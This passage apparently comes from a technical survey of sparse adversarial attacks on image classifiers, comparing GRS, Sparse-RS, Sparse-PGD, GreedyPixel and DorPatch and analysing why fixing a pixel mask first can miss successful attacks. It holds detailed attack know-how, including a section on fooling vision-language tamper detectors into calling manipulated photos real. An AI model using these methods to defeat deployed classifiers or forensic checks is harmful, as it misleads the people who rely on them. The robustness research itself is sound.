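1. Accept a change only if it improves the actual margin.
2. Favour the pixels that the gradient ranks highly when adding to the mask, but follow the ranking loosely.
3. Follow the ranking more closely when choosing which pixels to remove.
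4. Set a new pixel's value from the sign of the gradient, and don't spend steps adjusting it afterwards.
5. Don't propose the same pixel again until the search has accepted a change.

GRS draws pixels at random, favoring those ranked higher. Each pixel's weight is exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its predicted benefit exceeds the average, and T is the temperature. At T = 4, the setting for adding pixels, a pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, compared with 55 times at T = 1.

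A low temperature is risky because a few pixels can have extreme scores. On three of the robust ImageNet models, T = 2 effectively limited the choice to about two of the roughly 50,000 pixels outside the mask. In tuning tests on two of these models, adding pixels at T = 1 left 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly labelled, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

The gradient is often a better guide to which pixels to remove than to which pixels to add. GRS estimates the contribution of a pixel in the mask by multiplying its change by the gradient, as the Carlini and Wagner attack does. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between this estimate and the actual loss from removing the pixel was 0.63 to 0.65, compared with only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding pixels. (A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The error bound is no tighter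 for removal, so the difference is a finding about these models and doesn't follow from the theory.

GRS therefore uses T = 1 for removal. On those four models, removing the pixels it chose at this setting reduced the margin by 35% to 37% less than removing pixels at random. At T = 4, the reduction was only 13% to 14% smaller than with random removal.

When GRS adds a pixel, it sets each channel to 0 or 1, using the gradient to choose between them. The resulting colour was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. The advantage is modest, but choosing the colour this way requires no extra run of the model. A version that used a quarter of its steps to adjust existing values did no better.

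Without the ban on repeats, GRS would waste steps proposing the same few top-ranked pixels after each rejection, because the gradient stays the same until GRS accepts a change. GRS clears the list of banned pixels after every accepted change, or when too few pixels are left to choose from.

### Results, and what the acceptance test shows

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with sparse-AutoAttack and its member attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and 5 ImageNet models, using images not used for tuning. In 17 of the 18 settings, GRS matched or beat the strongest single member and either beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in 8 settings and significantly weaker in one.

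GRS also takes less computation than the full ensemble. If a forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two, GRS uses 3 units per iteration, while the full ensemble can use 7. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as running all three members in full.

The table gives robust accuracy for six of the settings. The budget is 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The last column is for a version of GRS that accepts every proposal.

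| Data and model | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | GRS, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every pixel | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small ℓ2 changes | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 87.2% |
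| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, robust vision transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 43.7% |

Greedy acceptance has by far the largest effect of any rule. In the ten settings where it was tested, accepting every proposal instead left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken. On CIFAR-10, giving new pixels random extreme colours left 0.9 to 2.5 points more images unbroken, and choosing pixels without the gradient left 0.5 to 1.3 points more.

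Accepting every step may not hurt Sparse-PGD as much as it hurts GRS. GRS draws its proposals partly at random, so a version that accepts them all wanders between masks. Sparse-PGD also accepts every step but follows the gradient directly, and it does better than that version of GRS in every row of the table. The test shows that loosely guided random proposals need a strict acceptance rule, but not how much Sparse-PGD would gain from one.

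The measurements also don't explain why gradient guidance helps GRS on the sTRADES model. There, the gradient tends to rank worse choices above better ones, both for adding pixels and for removing them, so GRS should gain nothing from the rankings. Yet it beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and replacing its gradient-guided choices with random ones weakens it on this model too.

### Why these methods can still miss the smallest mask

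None of these methods guarantees the smallest successful mask. SAPF may not converge, and SAIF's convergence guarantee covers only local solutions. σ-zero returns the smallest successful mask it found during its search. GRS never accepts a worse margin, so its search can get stuck.

Suppose an attacker may change two pixels of the handwritten 3, and the margin starts at −0.8. Darkening both gaps adds 1 to the margin, but darkening only one adds nothing. Two other pixels add 0.3 each, so a greedy search may choose those two and reach −0.2. Replacing either with one of the gaps lowers the margin to −0.5, so the search rejects the swap. It can reach 0.2, the margin with both gaps darkened, only by replacing both pixels at once.

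Sparse-RS and GRS swap several pixels at once only in the early part of a run. Even then, on a 784-pixel image, a random two-pixel swap would darken exactly the two gaps about once in 1.2 million attempts. The gradient is zero at both gaps, so it doesn't help.

Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS also work with a fixed budget, so finding a small mask requires running them at several budgets. Under attack by an earlier version of GRS, one robust CIFAR-10 model still labelled 45.2% of images correctly at a budget of 5 pixels, 22.5% at 10, 9.5% at 15 and 0.4% at 30. Only exact verification could show that no 5-pixel mask works on the images where the 5-pixel attack failed.

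The comparison with sparse-AutoAttack shows that a strong search can miss a successful mask that exists within the budget. Among 21,000 attack attempts on CIFAR-10, GRS broke 455 images that all three members of the ensemble failed to break, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed, for a total of 718 such cases.

Restarting from a different random mask fixes some of these failures. Two 10,000-step runs of the earlier version of GRS beat a single 23,000-step run on 9 of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. This fits the earlier suggestion to run GRAPHITE's random-order search twice and keep the better mask.

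## What is lost by fixing the mask first

A two-stage method can choose a mask in which no perturbation works, even when another mask of the same size would allow a successful attack. The second stage changes only the values inside the mask, so it can't correct a bad choice of mask. Whether the method fails in this way depends on how strongly the pixels interact.

### A four-pixel example

The following example is invented and doesn't come from any of the papers. An image has four mid-grey pixels. The letters a, b, c and d stand for the changes to them, on a scale where −1 turns a pixel black and 1 turns it white. The attacker may change two pixels, and the attack succeeds if the score

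3a + 2b − 6cd

reaches 5.5. Suppose the first stage uses a fixed fill that sets every change to 1, and picks the pair with the highest score. Another option is to add up the sizes of the slopes at the original image, which are 3, 2, 0 and 0. The table compares both rules with the best score that any perturbation can reach inside each mask.

| Mask | Score with the fill | Sum of slopes | Best possible score |
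|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a, c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a, d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b, d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c, d | −6 | 0 | 6 |

Both rules choose a and b, which limits the second stage to 5. Setting c to 1 and d to −1 would have given 6. The fill ranks c and d last because it moves both pixels in the same direction, and they help only when they move in opposite directions. The slopes rank them last because each pixel has no effect while the other is 0.

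Without the product term, the score is 3a + 2b, so each pixel contributes the same amount whatever happens to the others, as with a linear classifier. Both rules still choose a and b, and no other pair does better. The attack fails, but so would every other two-pixel attack.

With the product term, the loss from fixing the mask first can be arbitrarily large. If the term were −60cd instead of −6cd, the best pair would score 60 and the two-stage method would still score 5. The two-stage method also scores 5 with a budget of three pixels, because the fill uses a, b and at most one of the other two. The example still works without multiplying pixels together, which ordinary networks don't do directly. Replacing −6cd with 6·ReLU(c − d − 1) leaves every entry in the last column unchanged, and both rules still choose a and b.

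The Carlini and Wagner attack can find the right pair because it optimises the values before it removes any pixels. In the shortest successful perturbation of all four pixels, c and d contribute about 3.3 each, compared with 1.5 for a and 0.7 for b. The attack therefore removes b, then a. But the slopes for c and d are both zero at the original image, so the attack has to start slightly away from it.

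### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Greedy selection builds a mask by repeatedly adding the pixel that raises the score most. It has a guarantee if the score has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A score f is submodular if, for every mask X contained in a larger mask Y, and every pixel x outside Y,

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y).

In other words, adding a pixel to the smaller mask helps at least as much as adding it to the larger one.

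If f is also monotone and gives the empty mask a score of 0, greedy selection of k pixels reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with k pixels. At each step, adding all k pixels of the best mask to the current mask would close the whole gap between their scores. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those pixels alone must sum to at least the gap, so at least one pixel closes at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best score, and this fraction is never more than 1/e.

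In the five-set instance from the NP-completeness proof, greedy search can do as badly as its guarantee allows. If the score is the number of covered elements and k = 2, greedy search is guaranteed at least 1 − (1/2)² = 75% of the best possible score. The best pair covers all four elements, but a greedy search that starts with S₃ covers only three. That meets the guarantee but isn't a cover. Likewise, an attacker who reaches 63% of the best possible score may fail to change the label.

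In the four-pixel example, the best possible score inside a mask is not a submodular function of the mask. Adding pixel d to the empty mask gains nothing, but adding it to a mask that contains c gains 6.

Some classifiers do have submodular scores. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, study attacks that replace words. For a given set of words, their f is the highest output for the target label that an attacker can reach by replacing only those words, so it already accounts for the best replacements. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard and state that f is submodular for two restricted kinds of text classifier.

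One type of network the theorem covers is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a memory. The memory must be a single number, and the weights on the memory and the output must be positive. The activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that equal increases in its input have smaller and smaller effects. A ReLU isn't concave, because it is flat at first and then rises.

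The other is a convolutional network that applies filters to windows of consecutive words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower a filter's response. These conditions don't guarantee the result when a window contains several words. The small network for the handwritten 3 is a counterexample (not from the paper) if we treat its two gaps as two words in one window. Its ReLU(2u + 2v − 3) outputs 0 when only one input changes from 0 to 1, and 1 when both do, so the second change raises the output more than the first. The result holds if each window contains one word and each word has one possible replacement.

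Image networks break these conditions. Many use ReLUs and overlapping windows, and their weights can be positive or negative. Changing one pixel may therefore have little effect until others change too, or may cancel the effect of changing another. A trained network could still be close to submodular on many images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports nearly additive single swaps, which is consistent with that, but a high average correlation doesn't rule out a few strongly interacting pixels, and two were enough in the example.

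Lei and colleagues also tested how much it helps to consider several changes together. Their method uses gradients to choose up to five words at a time, then tests combinations of replacements for them. The table shows how often three methods changed the label given by a convolutional classifier with three-word windows, when each method could replace up to 20% of the words.

| Task | Linear approximation | One word at a time | Up to five words together |
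|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Testing words together also took only about a quarter as long as testing them one at a time. Interactions between words may not explain the whole gain, because the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during the test. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement.

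### Keeping a mask chosen on the original image

GreedyPixel nearly follows the second rule in the four-pixel example. It ranks pixels by their gradients on the original image, then sets their values one at a time without revising the order. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limits GreedyPixel to the top k pixels, which fixes the mask in advance. The table shows robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack.

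| Models | GreedyPixel | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 models, 20 pixels | 48–69% | 6–18% | 3–12% |
| Five ImageNet models, 50 pixels | 19–59% | 5–40% | 3–26% |

Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, yet it does much better than GreedyPixel on these models because it can keep replacing pixels. GreedyPixel did slightly better than both versions of Sparse-PGD in one exception elsewhere in the results, the CIFAR-10 model trained against Sparse-PGD with the sAT method. It left 73.5% of that model's images correctly labelled, but Sparse-RS left only 35.2%.

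The gap is larger than the loss from fixing a mask, because GreedyPixel also sets the values one at a time, whereas a typical second stage optimises them all together. Running a full second stage inside GreedyPixel's masks would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of pixels and how much from their values. The result also covers only one way of choosing a mask. A mask chosen by removing blocks and measuring the effect, as in GRAPHITE, might lose much less.

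### DorPatch with two different solvers

He et al. compared their two-stage method with ADMM, the joint solver used in SAPF, on the same DorPatch objective. Both methods could change 12% of an ImageNet photograph.

Both were also tested against PatchCleanser, a defense that covers parts of the image with blank squares. It certifies a label if the model predicts that label with each square and each pair of squares in place, even if the label is wrong. The last three columns show how often PatchCleanser certified a wrong label when set up for patches covering 3%, 6% and 12% of the image.

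| Solver | Correct labels, no defence | Correct labels, PatchCleanser | Wrong label certified, 3% | 6% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 75.8% |
| Joint (ADMM) | 1.2% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% | 16.1% |

Without the defence, the two solvers differ by 0.4 percentage points, but they differ far more in certified wrong labels. To get a certificate, the attack has to work under many different occlusions, so DorPatch trains it on 128 randomly occluded copies of the image per iteration. He and colleagues suggest that ADMM's multipliers are hard to tune when the occlusions keep changing. They add that ADMM has more variables and settings to balance, and can be slow to converge to an accurate solution.

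This is good evidence that a simple two-stage solver can beat a more elegant joint one in practice. It is weaker evidence about choosing the mask separately, because DorPatch's first stage already updates a fractional mask and the pattern together, and only the second stage holds the mask fixed. DorPatch doesn't report how many iterations the ADMM version ran, how long it took or how much it was tuned. SAPF also did poorly in other researchers' tests, so newer joint methods might do better on the same objective.

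### When freezing a mask helps

Joint updates can go wrong when a method recomputes the mask from a result that the perturbation is changing. *JECA²* (Qian, 2026) measured this in attacks on vision-language models that judge whether a photograph has been tampered with, where the aim is to make the model call a tampered photograph real.

Unlike the masks discussed so far, the mask in JECA² marks the region that the model predicts was tampered with, and the loss uses it to draw the model's attention elsewhere. The perturbation may slightly change every pixel, inside or outside the mask. In the version without access to the true region, the attack takes the mask from the model's own prediction. As the perturbation changes that prediction, the mask moves, which changes the loss that guides the next perturbation.

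Without stabilisation, the mask became less stable during the run. Qian measured the change in overlap between masks from consecutive iterations, where an overlap of 1 means identical masks. The average change was 0.08 per iteration over the first 20 iterations, 0.12 over the next 30 and 0.15 over the last 50.

The remedy has three parts. The attack keeps the initial mask for 50 iterations, then updates it every ten iterations by mixing 80% of the old mask with 20% of the new prediction. It also fills small holes and gaps in the mask. The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, measured on 500 validation images.

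| Version | Attack success | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|
| Mask recomputed without stabilisation | 72.3% | 65% |
| Initial mask frozen for 50 iterations | 77.8% | 82% |
| Gradual updates added | 80.2% | 91% |
| Gaps filled as well | 81.5% | 95% |

Freezing the mask accounts for 5.5 of the 9.2 percentage points gained. Gradual updates then add 2.4 points, which suggests that revising the mask later still helps. Qian didn't test a mask frozen for the whole run, so the results support delaying and slowing the updates more than they support fixing the mask permanently. The results also may not carry over to sparse attacks, where the mask determines which pixels can change and doesn't come from the model's prediction.

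### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest change to a two-stage method is to repeat it, choosing a new mask for the improved perturbation and then optimising the values again. The attacker can then use improvements to the perturbation that came too late to affect the original mask, as they did in one of GRAPHITE's attacks on a triangular sign. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* makes a related criticism of attacks that fix the number of pixels in advance.

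 That 2021 paper points out that they can change more pixels than necessary, which a second round of removal might correct.

Each extra round takes about as many queries as the stages it repeats. In the earlier illustration with 500 blocks and 100 transformations, GRAPHITE needs about 111,000 queries, including 20,000 for boosting. Repeating fine removal and boosting would add as many as 60,000 more. Zhong and Liu avoid separate rounds in Sparse-PGD by updating both the mask and the perturbation values in every iteration.

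Alternating between the mask and the perturbation can also get stuck. In the four-pixel example, the second stage leaves a and b at 1. If c and d keep their fill values, a and b remain the best pair, so another round changes nothing. In face-recognition tests by Wei and colleagues, the alternating method did worse than the two-step one, although the two methods also built their patterns differently.

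Restarting from a different fill can break this deadlock. If each pixel in the fill is randomly black or white, c and d have opposite values half the time, and the first stage then picks them. The chance that five random fills all fail is 1 in 32. Success becomes much less likely as more pixels need particular values at the same time. If ten pixels each need one particular extreme value, a random fill has a 1 in 1,024 chance of setting them all correctly.

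Each restart requires another full run, but it can be a better use of computation than a longer run. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared two runs of an earlier version of GRS against the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. The two runs used at most 6 units of computation per image, and the ensemble used at most 7. The two runs left fewer images unbroken on 11 configurations, the same number on one and more on one. GRS also revises its mask during each run, so these results don't show how much restarts would help a method that fixes its mask.

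An attacker can also keep several masks from the first stage and optimise a perturbation inside each. GRAPHITE would need 80,000 more boosting queries for five masks than for one. The attacker could use fewer queries by giving each mask a short trial and continuing only with the best, but this might discard a mask whose best values take longer to find. A shortlist also works only if the first stage ranks the right mask fairly high. In the four-pixel example, the right mask, c and d, ranks last of the six pairs, so the attacker would have to try all six.

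Swapping pixels after the second stage doesn't depend on that ranking. With 20 pixels in the mask of a 32×32 image, there are 20 × 1,004 = 20,080 single swaps. Testing each with one guess at the new pixel's value takes about as many runs of the model as two full Sparse-RS searches, and many more if the values of the other pixels in the mask also have to change. Single swaps still don't solve the four-pixel example, because replacing a or b alone lowers the best score from 5 to 3 or less. The attacker has to replace both at once, and the 20-pixel mask has about 96 million double swaps.

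### Which comparisons use equal budgets

A method may outperform another because it chooses the mask better or because it uses more computation. The table lists what is known about the computation budgets in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Computing budget | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|
| Patch position fixed or moved during the attack | Up to 10,000 iterations each | Depends on the dataset |
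| JECA² mask recomputed or stabilised | 100 iterations each | Stabilised |
| Two short GRS runs or one long run | 6 and 6.9 units | Two runs, on 9 of 13 configurations |
| GreedyPixel or GRS | Same nominal limit, actual work not reported | GRS |
| DorPatch with two stages or ADMM | Up to 10,000 iterations for two stages, not reported for ADMM | Two stages |
| Words replaced singly or up to five together | About a quarter of the time for the groups | Groups |
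| Face patch found in two steps or simultaneously | 2,330 and 34 queries, not counting surrogate models | Simultaneous |

Equal numbers of iterations don't always mean equal computation. An iteration of GRS or Sparse-PGD, for example, takes three times as much computation as one of Sparse-RS. He and colleagues gave 10,000 iterations each to DorPatch and the attacks they compared it with, but every DorPatch iteration processes 128 occluded copies of the image.

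The comparison of patch positions in the first row comes from the same tests and comes closest to measuring directly how much fixing the mask weakens the attack. LaVAN keeps its patch at a random position, while LOAP, another attack, moves the patch as it optimises the pattern. With patches covering 3% of the image, accuracy on ImageNet was 6.2% under LaVAN and 4.7% under LOAP. On CIFAR-10 it was 4.9% and 5.3%, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 1.6% and 2.3%. Moving the patch therefore strengthened the attack slightly on ImageNet but not on the two CIFAR datasets. However, random positions already worked so well on these undefended models that there was little room for improvement. Smaller patches or more robust models would make a harder test.
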